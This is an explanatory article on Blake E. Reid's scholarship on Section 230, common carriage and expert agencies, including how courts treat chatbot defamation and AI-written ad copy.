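# Blake E. Reid on Section 230, technology policy and the regulation of AI

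## Reid's career and the law behind the arguments

Blake E. Reid is an American legal scholar at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder who works on telecommunications, internet, copyright and disability law. Much of Reid's writing concerns online platforms' protection against lawsuits over what their users post. Reid also writes about which laws and agencies should govern communications technology, and about disabled people's access to it. Most of this work is about platforms such as social networks and search engines, but some of it deals with AI directly. Any conclusions about AI drawn from the rest are the reader's inferences, not Reid's positions.

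The central statute in the work is Section 230, a 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

### From student attorney to professor

Reid earned a computer science degree from the University of Colorado in 2004 and a law degree in 2010, according to Colorado Law's faculty page *Blake E. Reid*. In between, Reid worked as a student attorney in the law school's Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic, where students do legal work for real clients under professors' supervision. Brad Bernthal, who launched the clinic, introduced Reid at the Silicon Flatirons Center's *Generative AI and Copyright Conference* (2023) as a former "star student" who had won a copyright exemption for security researchers.

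After law school Reid clerked for Justice Nancy E. Rice on the Colorado Supreme Court, then worked at Georgetown Law's Institute for Public Representation as a staff attorney and graduate fellow in First Amendment and media law. In 2013 Reid returned to Colorado and directed the clinic for ten years. According to Reid's personal website, the clinic appeared during that time before bodies including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Congress, the US Supreme Court and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

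In 2023 Reid left the clinic and joined the research faculty. Reid is now Associate Professor of Law and Faculty Director of the Telecom & Platforms Initiative at the Silicon Flatirons Center, the law school's technology policy center. Reid already worked at the center before changing jobs, since Colorado Law's *Getting to know Prof. Blake Reid* (2023) announced that Reid would "continue" as a faculty director there. In the same interview, Reid described wanting to be a "translation layer" between people who build and use technology and people who make policy about it.

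Reid came to AI fairly late in this career, and partly through copyright. Although Reid usually worked on telecoms and platforms, Reid was the lead organizer of the 2023 conference on generative AI, and explained to the audience that AI's encounter with the legal system raised questions about the future of the internet as a whole. One question on the agenda was whether copyright is the right lens for AI policy at all. Reid put it to the speakers without answering it in the introduction.

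### A filing from 2008

The exemption that Bernthal mentioned goes back to a December 2008 filing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to break the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, even works they obtained lawfully. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works from the ban. Halderman (2008) asked for one of these exemptions in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*. Reid, still a law student, was first on the list of representatives, ahead of three professors.

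The client, J. Alex Halderman, was a computer security researcher at the University of Michigan. In 2003 he had published an analysis of a copy-protection system for music CDs. Its maker, SunnComm, threatened to sue under the DMCA and then backed down.

Halderman and the clinic argued that the locks could themselves be dangerous. From 2005, copy-protection software on Sony's music CDs had opened security holes in more than half a million PCs, and the Librarian had responded with an exemption that covered only CDs. SafeDisc, a later system for protecting PC games, had a flaw that allowed an attacker with some access to a machine to take it over. SafeDisc came preinstalled on nearly every copy of Windows XP, so Halderman and the clinic put the number of exposed machines at close to one billion. The flaw was first described publicly more than six years after SafeDisc's release, and only after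 a researcher noticed malware already exploiting it. Nobody had done a rigorous independent study of a third system, SecuROM, so nobody could confirm or rule out players' claims that it disabled their firewalls. Halderman and the clinic blamed the DMCA at least in part, arguing that researchers avoided these systems because studying them risked a lawsuit.

They asked for an exemption covering literary works, sound recordings and audiovisual works on PCs or, failing that, one limited to video games. The Librarian chose video games in the final rule, published as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010). Under the terms in the Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures*, a person may break the lock on a PC game solely to test for, investigate or correct security flaws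 in good faith. The tester must use the results mainly to improve security, and must not handle them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement or other lawbreaking.

The Librarian gave more than the clinic had asked for in one respect. The clinic's wording covered only locks that create or exploit security flaws, and a researcher can hardly know whether a lock does so before testing it. The final wording has no such condition.

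When Reid was director, the clinic again represented Felten and Halderman before the Copyright Office on security research, this time with other students doing the work. Another long-standing client was TDI, an organisation of deaf and hard-of-hearing people. In 2019, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning* (2019), TDI and other groups asked the FCC to open an inquiry into the quality of live television captions. As counsel to TDI, Reid urged the agency to issue guidance on one kind of automated system, the speech recognition software that turns speech into text, several years before the conference on generative AI.

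Reid's research overlaps closely with these clients' interests in copyright, telecommunications and disability. It is a fairly safe inference that the clients shaped his choice of subjects. In the 2023 interview with Colorado Law, Reid mentioned clients the clinic had served for a decade or more, and separately named the accessibility of communications platforms as a current research focus.

### Section 230

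Under American common law, a publisher such as a newspaper could be liable for printing someone else's defamatory statement if it had been negligent, even if it did not know the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's online *Bulletin*, recounts how two courts applied this distinction to early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared on its forum. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated its forums therefore took on more legal risk than one that did not. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, in large part to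 undo that result.

The official text of Section 230 is in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its most important part, subsection (c)(1), is a single 26-word sentence. Under it, "no provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

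An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives multiple users access to a server. Social networks, review sites and internet access providers all qualify. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part", two parties can be responsible for the same piece of content. A company can also be a protected service for one sentence on its website and the information content provider of another. Holmes notes in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, that services remain legally responsible for information they have developed themselves.

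A separate provision, (c)(2), protects services that remove or restrict material in good faith because they consider it obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Subsection (e) sets out the carveouts, the areas of law that Section 230 leaves alone:

- Federal prosecutors can enforce any federal criminal statute against an online service, including the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children.
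- Intellectual property law applies as it would if Section 230 did not exist.
- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts wiretapping and access to stored messages, continues to apply, and so do similar state laws.
- Since 2018, people can bring federal civil claims over sex trafficking where the conduct behind the claim violates the federal trafficking statute. States can also prosecute such conduct, and in some circumstances the promotion or facilitation of prostitution.

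States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody can sue or impose liability under state or local laws that are inconsistent with it. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Section 230 therefore has no general exception for state criminal law, though it has one for federal criminal law. The trafficking carveout is the most recent change to the text. PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, a copy of the statute updated in September 2026, lists no amendment after 2018.

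### Who can the restaurant sue?

Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant served meat its chef knew was spoiled, and the restaurant loses business. State defamation law gives the restaurant a cause of action, meaning a legal ground to sue.

The restaurant can sue the customer, who created the statement and is therefore its information content provider. A claim against the site for hosting the review will fail, because it would treat the site as the publisher of someone else's words, and none of the carveouts covers defamation. The claim usually fails even if the restaurant has written to the site, proved that the review is false and asked for its removal. Under the old rule for distributors, that letter would have exposed the site to liability. But in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which Holmes describes as influential, a federal appeals court read Section 230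 as ruling out distributor liability too, and courts have mostly read the statute broadly since.

If one of the site's editors adds the headline "Chef knowingly serves rotten meat" to the review, the restaurant can sue the site over the headline because the site wrote it. If the editor had only corrected the customer's spelling, the site would still be protected. Another customer who reposts the review unchanged has the same protection as the site, because (c)(1) covers users as well as providers. If the review includes a photograph that the customer copied without permission, Section 230 does not protect the site from the photographer's copyright claim, although copyright law has its own defences.

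The case is harder when a site uses software to summarise its reviews and publishes a summary containing an accusation no customer made. The definition of an information content provider still applies, and somebody has to decide who created the accusation.

Section 230 matters only when a plaintiff has a cause of action. If Congress repealed it, the restaurant would still have to prove defamation, and a diner who complained only that the site's star ratings were unhelpful would probably have no claim. Carveouts also depend on an underlying cause of action. The 2018 amendment, for example, let trafficking victims use a federal civil claim that another statute already provided.

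The federal appeals court for the western states treats Section 230 as a defence to liability and not as a right to avoid being sued, though people often call it an "immunity" (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, FindLaw). Thousands of plaintiffs have sued Meta, alleging among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in adolescents. Meta lost part of its Section 230 argument in the trial court and tried to appeal at once, but the appeals court dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026 (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the full court had ruled in 2008 that the statute must also protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles".

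The ruling makes little difference to the review site if the trial judge dismisses the restaurant's claim early. If the judge refuses, a site in one of those states will generally have to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal on Section 230, and may have to pay for a trial first.

The limits of (c)(1) are also unsettled. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court could have decided whether (c)(1) protects a platform's recommendations of other people's content. Several justices said at the hearing that they were confused, and the Court resolved the case on other grounds.

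### The First Amendment, the FCC and the ADA

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how federal and state governments can restrict speech. A law ordering a review site to delete a post might violate it, but the site can delete the post on its own without violating it, because the amendment does not bind private companies. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court relied on the amendment to strike down criminal penalties for sending "indecent" messages to minors. Those penalties were part of the Communications Decency Act, and the ruling left Section 230, which was part of the same legislation, in force.

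The FCC is the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and broadcasting. It writes and enforces detailed rules under statutes Congress has passed, and members of the public can petition it for new rules. For example, the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) is an order on television captions, issued in a proceeding named after a petition from TDI.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans discrimination against disabled people in employment, in state and local government and, under Title III, in private businesses open to the public. Those businesses must make reasonable changes to their practices and provide aids such as interpreters or captions where disabled customers need them, unless this would fundamentally alter the service or impose an undue burden. Congress wrote Title III with physical places such as shops, hotels and cinemas in mind, and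 courts disagree about how far it covers businesses that exist only online.

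## Section 230: when to narrow it, and whether it covers AI outputs

In early 2021, people kept asking Reid how Congress should reform Section 230. Reid always asked what problem they were trying to solve, and they invariably replied that both parties agreed on the need for reform. Reid answered at length in a post on Reid's blog. The post, which appeared well over a year before ChatGPT, is about platforms and does not discuss text written by AI systems.

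### Substantive and procedural protection

Reid distinguishes two protections that Section 230 gives platforms. The substantive protection lets them carry, rank or remove users' content more or less as they like, subject to the carveouts. The procedural protection lets them end lawsuits over those choices early and cheaply.

The procedural protection matters even when a platform has done nothing wrong. Suppose the restaurant in the earlier example really did serve spoiled meat but sues the review site anyway. The site should win with or without Section 230, because a true statement is not defamatory. But Section 230 allows a judge to dismiss the case at the start, before the site has to spend what may be months collecting evidence about the restaurant's kitchen.

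In a 2026 defence of Section 230, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that asking a judge to dismiss a case at the start usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. Cato relies here on Engine, a group that supports start-ups and has an interest in the answer, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were considerably exaggerated.

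The procedural protection is weaker now than when Reid wrote, because the Ninth Circuit ruled against immediate appeals in the Meta case. EFF contrasts Meta with government officials, who can appeal immediately when a judge denies them "qualified immunity".

### Repeal, carveouts and conditions

Reid thinks full repeal would solve no actual problem. Section 230 is almost as old as the commercial internet, so judges have spent decades dismissing cases without deciding how contract, tort or discrimination law applies to platforms, or how far the First Amendment limits those laws. Repeal would open all those questions at once. It would also make hopeless lawsuits more expensive to defeat. Reid cites a survey in which the Internet Association found that judges in a range of Section 230 cases had also found faults in the underlying claims, but he warns that the association's members included many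 large platforms.

A supporter of repeal could use the first point to argue that, if Section 230 has kept courts from working out what platforms owe people, removing it would let them begin. Reid mainly objects to removing it everywhere at once without first deciding what is wrong. That is a good reason to avoid sudden repeal but a weaker reason to keep the statute exactly as it is, which Reid does not argue for.

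A carveout looks more careful because it removes Section 230's protection only for particular conduct. Reid's objection to most carveouts begins with the fact that a plaintiff would still need a cause of action. Almost all existing carveouts are for areas of law that already put duties on platforms, such as copyright law, which has a detailed procedure for taking down infringing material.

Much of what people dislike about platforms breaks no law. For example, people usually have no legal grounds to sue a social network for hosting a false claim about vaccines or for deleting a politician's account. If Congress made an exception to Section 230 for either, plaintiffs would usually still lose.

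Unlike the largest platforms, smaller competitors often cannot afford to defend against those lawsuits, so Reid suspects that a carveout meant to punish "Big Tech" would mostly hurt its rivals.

This argument works very well against proposed carveouts for political bias or misinformation, where there is usually no underlying claim. It has little force where Section 230 is the only thing defeating a good claim, such as the restaurant's claim over a false review. Reid accepts that some claims would succeed without the statute.

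Congress could instead ban the conduct directly, but Reid expects many such bans to violate the First Amendment. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule requiring platforms to be politically neutral, and rules against lawful hate speech or disinformation would face similar First Amendment problems. The Supreme Court has since given this view some support in a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted moderation. The majority wrote that a platform's editorial judgments about its feed are protected expression, though it did not finally decide whether the laws were valid.

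Some reformers try to get around the problem by making Section 230 conditional, so that a platform could still favour one party but would lose its protection if it did. Reid doubts that this works. If Congress cannot order a platform to be neutral, it might also be barred from threatening the platform with expensive lawsuits for not being neutral. Reid makes this point cautiously, quoting the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's description of the relevant case law as an "enormous hairball", and it is the least certain part of the argument.

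### Exceptions Reid would consider

Reid does not conclude that Congress should leave Section 230 alone. The post recommends being more open to carveouts for specific, well-justified bodies of law that fit with the First Amendment, and it suggests some candidates:

- Anti-discrimination law. Harvard had partial success using Section 230 against a disability lawsuit over uncaptioned videos, even though courts have repeatedly upheld captioning requirements against First Amendment challenges.
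- Tort claims over severe harassment.
- Product liability for online retailers such as Amazon, when they sell broken products that injure people.

*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), which Reid counts among the worst cases, shows what a harassment carveout might change. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend made fake dating profiles of him, and more than 1,400 men turned up at Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Several platforms removed the fake accounts, according to the Cato Institute, but Grindr did not. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Grindr.

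Even these carveouts would be hard to write. Tort law varies between states, and specialist regulators might handle some technical questions better than judges. The 2018 trafficking carveout is a discouraging precedent. Reid calls the push for it "extraordinarily harmful". Cato reports that platforms responded to it by removing sex education and sex workers' safety advice, and that prosecutors rarely used the law against traffickers.

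Reid is lukewarm about rules that would make platforms explain how they moderate. A dominant company can describe its practices vaguely, or admit to them and carry on. Users need some way to act on what they learn, such as a competitor to move to. Reid would rather reform the laws that make it harder for outsiders to examine platforms, including the ban on breaking digital locks, which the clinic challenged in 2008. Punishing platforms for breaking their own rules has a similar weakness, because they could make the rules weaker or vaguer.

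Reid is more torn about notice-and-takedown, in which a platform must remove material after a complaint. People have abused the procedure under copyright law for two decades, and Reid expects worse abuse if it spreads to subjects where illegality is harder to judge. But victims like Herrick have no remedy against the platform, and Reid thinks anyone who opposes letting them sue should at least be open to something more modest. Congress adopted a version of notice-and-takedown in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to deal with reports of intimate images shared without consent. Cato objects that false reports carry no penalty, which is much the same fault Reid found in the copyright system.

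### Critics and defenders of the statute

Law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, longtime critics of Section 230, argue that courts have stretched it far beyond its text and purpose. Judges have protected sites that knew about illegal activity and deliberately left it up, and even sites that solicited it. One of their examples is Armslist, an online marketplace for guns. In 2012 a man barred by a restraining order from buying a gun bought one through the site and used it to kill his wife and two of her co-workers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Armslist. Citron and Franks object that much online activity, including gun sales, is not speech in the relevant sense. They also fault Congress for never making the protection depend on responsible moderation.

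The Cato Institute thinks courts are already drawing a sensible line between hosting content and creating it. Its main worry is that platforms will remove too much. For example, a platform that risks liability for posts about drug sales will also delete posts about recovery from addiction. Cato also cites a study in which 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with fewer than 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which fall under copyright's stricter rules. That comparison is weak evidence, since music start-ups also have to pay for licences.

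Reid agrees with Cato about repeal and about the danger to small companies, but sides with Citron and Franks against defenders who treat everything online as speech. Citron and Franks want a general standard of responsible behaviour, while Reid looks for particular legal claims that Section 230 should allow. Reid's approach deals better with the missing cause of action, because it starts from a law that somebody could enforce. It is also slower and will miss cases. For instance, product liability for retailers would not obviously have helped the Armslist victims' families, since Armslist introduced the buyer to the seller but did not sell the gun.

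### Who provides what a chatbot writes?

Reid has no known public position on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text or images. Other scholars have argued about this since 2023, mainly over whether the content comes from "another information content provider".

Courts usually decide whether a company helped to develop content by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover the compulsory questions and ready-made answers the site had written, which allowed users to discriminate, but did cover what users typed into a box for additional comments. As Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) note in *Authorbots*, the site ultimately escaped liability because the federal housing statute did not apply to renting out rooms.

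Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local accountant, and it makes up a fraud conviction. Jess Miers argued for immunity in a March 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Miers wrote that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from other people's text. Courts had already protected Google's automatic search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which Miers considered much the same. Miers also worried that people would bait chatbots into unlawful answers in order to sue, and that small developers could not survive the litigation. When a reader questioned the argument about other people's text, Miers conceded that it "isn't the strongest" and relied instead on the user's prompt.

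Neither point helps much in the accountant's case, because the user asked a neutral question and no web page mentioned a conviction. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, the law professor Eugene Volokh observes that every writer uses existing words, and that a blogger who built a false accusation from words taken from different web pages would still be responsible for it. He adds that immunity would leave the accountant with nobody to sue, whereas the restaurant could sue its customer.

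Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agreed in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" for content ChatGPT creates. Even Bambauer and Surdeanu, who favour broad protection for chatbots, think Section 230 probably does not apply to something a chatbot made up. But they doubt that the accountant would win, because defamation requires at least negligence and a program has no state of mind. That conclusion seems hasty, since a court could ask whether the company was negligent in building or supervising the program.

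If the chatbot accurately quotes a newspaper that wrongly reported a conviction, the company has a much better defence, because the accusation came from the newspaper. Bambauer and Surdeanu think Section 230 probably also protects a faithful paraphrase, and Volokh accepts that it may. By the same reasoning, Section 230 probably protects the review site's software-written summary if it accurately repeats customers' accusations, but not if it adds an accusation of its own. Proving where a statement came from can be difficult, and a chatbot's citation helps only if the cited page exists and contains the accusation.

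If a user asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter accusing an accountant of fraud, the accusation is still the user's, and the chatbot has done roughly what a copy editor does. If the user asks for a more persuasive letter and the chatbot invents a claim that the accountant forged a signature, it has contributed a new falsehood. The hard cases are in between, where the chatbot only makes the user's accusation sound more convincing. In 2023, Bambauer and Surdeanu found no similar case. They thought a court might treat the chatbot either as a partial developer of the letter or as a neutral tool, and that the user risked liability either way.

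Miers has since changed position on what the statute covers. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Miers says that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so the developers at least partly create the output and fall outside Section 230. Miers still thinks it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and now wants a new immunity designed for generative AI. Others still read the statute broadly. Louis Shaheen thinks that it protects generative AI companies and that this is harmful, according to the summary of Shaheen's article in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*.

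Reid's 2021 post suggests first asking which law a chatbot's output breaks, though applying the post to AI is an inference. Defamation law covers an invented conviction, but there may be no law against a politically slanted answer. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed denying Section 230 protection to generative AI altogether. Reid's objection to broad carveouts would apply to that bill wherever no other law covers the output. In a related argument directly about AI, Reid's Colorado colleague Margot Kaminski and her coauthor Meg Leta Jones say lawmakers should decide which values they are trying to protect before they regulate what AI systems produce.

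### Court rulings on AI content

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California decided two cases about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In both cases, fraudsters had used the adverts to draw people into WhatsApp groups and then promoted obscure Chinese shares to them before the price collapsed.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026) were financial professionals whose identities the scammers had used. They argued that Meta had helped to develop the adverts by using algorithms to spread them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, because the scammers alone had made the false endorsements and Meta's tools were neutral as to content. The intellectual property carveout did not save the claims over their names and likenesses, because those claims rested on state law and the Ninth Circuit reads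 the carveout as covering only federal intellectual property rights. A contract claim also failed, because Meta said in its terms only that it "aim[s]" to protect users, the sort of vagueness Reid had warned about.

In the other case, *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had fallen for such a scheme alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, had written some of the false text itself. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case, which is an example of AI rewriting in advertising, under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the decision at length.

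Seeborg did not find that Meta had written the adverts. Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to prove, so plaintiffs can survive an early motion by alleging facts that put the defence in doubt. In Reid's terms (again an inference), a company whose AI adds words to users' posts may lose the procedural protection even if it would eventually have won on the substantive protection.

Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case in June 2026, under a 1998 federal statute that blocks certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the 1998 statute. In July another judge followed the same reasoning in two similar cases. A federal securities claim remains possible in theory, but Goldman doubts that it would succeed. Reid's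 2021 point about platforms therefore also holds in these AI cases, because removing the immunity did not give the investors a claim that could win.

A platform does not lose its protection just because it uses AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the same court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate content.

Courts have based the main chatbot libel rulings on ordinary defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed it had not been negligent.

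Google did less well in Delaware, where Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, an activist and film-maker, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely told users that he had been accused of sexual assault and had a criminal record, and cited invented sources. Google argued that Starbuck had failed to allege damages, publication to third parties, or "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. It did not rely on Section 230. That may suggest its lawyers thought the defence was weak, but defendants can have tactical reasons for holding an argument back.

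Other lawsuits concern what people did after talking to a chatbot. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let a mother continue suing Character.AI and Google over her son's death, because the companies had not shown at that early stage that the First Amendment barred the case. OpenAI is now asking a Florida court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff would have to overcome that argument even if Section 230 did not exist.

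## Which laws and institutions should govern platforms and AI

In 2021, without waiting for Congress to change Section 230, Texas and Florida passed laws limiting what large social media platforms could remove. Texas banned platforms from blocking, demoting or otherwise "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint, while Florida mainly protected political candidates and news organisations. Both states compared the platforms to common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination.

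The comparison mattered because telephone companies have hardly ever claimed a First Amendment right to refuse calls. If a social network is like a telephone company, a state might be able to stop it from choosing among its users' posts. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid 2024) traces how the idea spread. The law professors Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh argued for versions of it, Justice Clarence Thomas cited Candeub repeatedly in a 2021 opinion, and a Texas legislator cited Thomas when debate on the bill opened. Texas then hired Candeub to write an expert report for the lawsuit over the law.

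### Common carriage

Reid argues that there is no single body of common carriage law to apply. People who invoke it conflate three separate questions: which businesses are common carriers, what they must do, and how far the First Amendment limits the rules.

Under one popular test, a company is a common carrier if it "holds itself out" as serving everybody. But a company that turns people away fails this test, so the test catches only companies that already behave as common carriers should. The FCC ran into this problem with its 2015 net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. The rules covered only providers that offered access to all or nearly all of the internet, so a provider that blocked enough websites might have escaped them. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, complained that this left little more than a ban on false advertising.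 Reid admits that the loophole was partly theoretical, because no internet provider had publicly shown interest in selling a "curated" internet.

Market power also fails as a test for common carriage. Reid thinks it can be a good reason to regulate a company, but many common carriers have had competitors, and nobody treats dominant pharmacies or candymakers as common carriers.

The rules vary just as much. In 1848 New York required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they received them, but let them arrange to send newspapers' messages first. A federal statute of 1888 instead required "equal facilities to all". In 1940 a federal appeals court found that Western Union had a duty to carry defamatory telegrams, while other courts held companies liable for knowingly carrying them.

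A state that wants to treat Facebook like a telegraph company still has to decide whether posts should appear in chronological order, whether newspapers should get priority and whether Facebook must carry libel. Reid also could not find an earlier regime that specifically banned viewpoint discrimination the way Texas did.

Supporters of the Texas law draw a different lesson from the telegraph. *Response to Regulatory Implications* points out that nineteenth-century telegraph companies refused to carry news stories that criticised them, and that common carrier principles applied to those refusals. Judges have also held that carrying other people's messages does not make those messages the company's own speech. Platforms have said much the same when relying on Section 230. Two FCC commissioners who defended the Texas law in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment added that the Supreme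 Court has upheld anti-discrimination rules for companies before, in cases about cable television and military recruiters at law schools.

The telegraph example is good evidence that the government can sometimes make a private company carry speech. Reid does not deny this, and he leaves open whether some carriage rules for platforms are constitutional. The law school case helps the commissioners less, since law schools are not common carriers. Reid makes the same complaint about Volokh, who relies mainly on three precedents, two of which are about shopping malls and law schools. If the best support for a carriage law comes from outside carriage law, calling it a carriage law adds little to the case for it.

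The point about Section 230 is harder to dismiss, but the statute also protects a platform's decisions to remove posts. The federal appeals court that blocked most of Florida's law took this as strong evidence that platforms are not common carriers. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about both states' laws, the Supreme Court's majority did not rely on common carriage. The majority's protection for feeds greatly weakens the common carriage argument for Facebook's News Feed, but weakens it less for a service such as private messaging.

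Reid would rather start from a particular problem and a particular kind of company. His example is discrimination against dog owners. If the only internet provider in town refuses to connect anyone with a dog licence, dog owners may have no other way to get online. If a forum for cat owners bans pictures of dogs, dog owners can go to a dog forum or start one. A law requiring both businesses to treat dogs and cats equally would make sense for the internet provider but be absurd for the forum. Search engines would need a different rule, because they exist to discriminate between relevant and irrelevant pages.

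Reid mentions AI only in passing in this argument, as one of several kinds of platform that Reid thinks are too different to be governed by a single rule. The article does not extend the method to AI, though a natural way to do so would be to separate a company that rents out computing power from one that runs a chatbot for teenagers.

### The case for expert agencies

After *NetChoice*, Reid turned to who should write the rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, Reid (2026) argues that scholars explaining the Supreme Court's decisions on communications law have paid too little attention to how carefully Congress and the FCC prepared the rules. Scholars usually attribute the decisions to differences between technologies, or to how strictly the Court examines each kind of speech restriction.

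The *Turner* cases on cable television are probably the clearest example. In 1992, after years of hearings, Congress required cable companies to reserve some channels for local broadcast stations because it feared that many stations would fail if they were dropped. The cable companies sued, arguing that the government was interfering with their choice of programmes.

In 1994 the Court decided that the law did not favour any particular message, so the government had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test. It had to show that the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The justices were not convinced that local stations were in danger, so they sent the case back for more evidence, which the parties spent another 18 months gathering. In 1997 the Court applied the same test to the same law, with much better evidence, and upheld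 it five to four.

The Court, Congress and the FCC had also been correcting one another for years. In the 1970s the FCC ordered larger cable systems to open channels to the public and local government. The Court ruled in 1979 that the agency lacked the authority to do this, and Congress supplied it in 1984.

In *NetChoice*, the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out which services the laws covered or how the laws would affect them. Reid calls the decision "a cry for help" from a Court that had lost the expert partner it used to rely on.

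The *Turner* cases only partly support Reid's argument. Better evidence could decide the outcome because the Court had already found that the law did not favour any message. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. More hearings probably would not have saved that law. Good preparation may therefore matter most for rules that are already fairly neutral, and how much it can achieve depends on the strictness of the test, which Reid thinks scholars overemphasise.

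Reid wants the Supreme Court to give power back to federal agencies and to rebuild working relationships with Congress and the lower courts. The FCC has engineers and economists and can revise a rule when part of it fails, while judges see only the disputes that people bring them. Reid blames the Court for part of the problem because it has been taking power away from agencies. In 2024, for example, it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An appeals court relied on that ruling in January 2025 when it struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality rules. Reid worries that state legislatures with little expertise are filling the gap, along with lower courts that sometimes resist the Supreme Court's precedents, particularly the court that upheld the Texas law.

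### Capture and political control

One objection is that agencies can end up serving the companies they regulate, or the president. Reid's own history of telecoms includes examples of both.

In the 1950s AT&T asked the FCC to support its ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a rubber cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC agreed that the cup was "deleterious to the telephone system", but a court overturned the decision in 1956. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on another device, the Carterfone, and it later allowed customers to connect any equipment that did not harm the network. This is roughly the kind of correction Reid wants, although it took well over a decade and began with the FCC siding with a monopoly.

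Political control is a more serious problem. In 2020 President Trump, who was fighting with Twitter, ordered a branch of the Commerce Department to ask the FCC to narrow Section 230. The FCC has adopted, repealed and readopted net neutrality rules as control of the White House changed. In 2023 one Republican commissioner wrote that if the agency could treat internet companies other than internet service providers as common carriers, it should start with those companies to protect free speech. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the FCC, to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review.

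Some critics do not want the FCC to have this power, however expertly it uses it. Broadcasters that give airtime to one political candidate must generally offer equal opportunities to the candidate's rivals, with exceptions for news programmes. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects to an FCC notice about this rule in its *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026). It argues that the rule is unconstitutional because it regulates speech by its content, and that the Supreme Court was wrong to let the government regulate broadcasters more heavily on the ground that radio frequencies are scarce.

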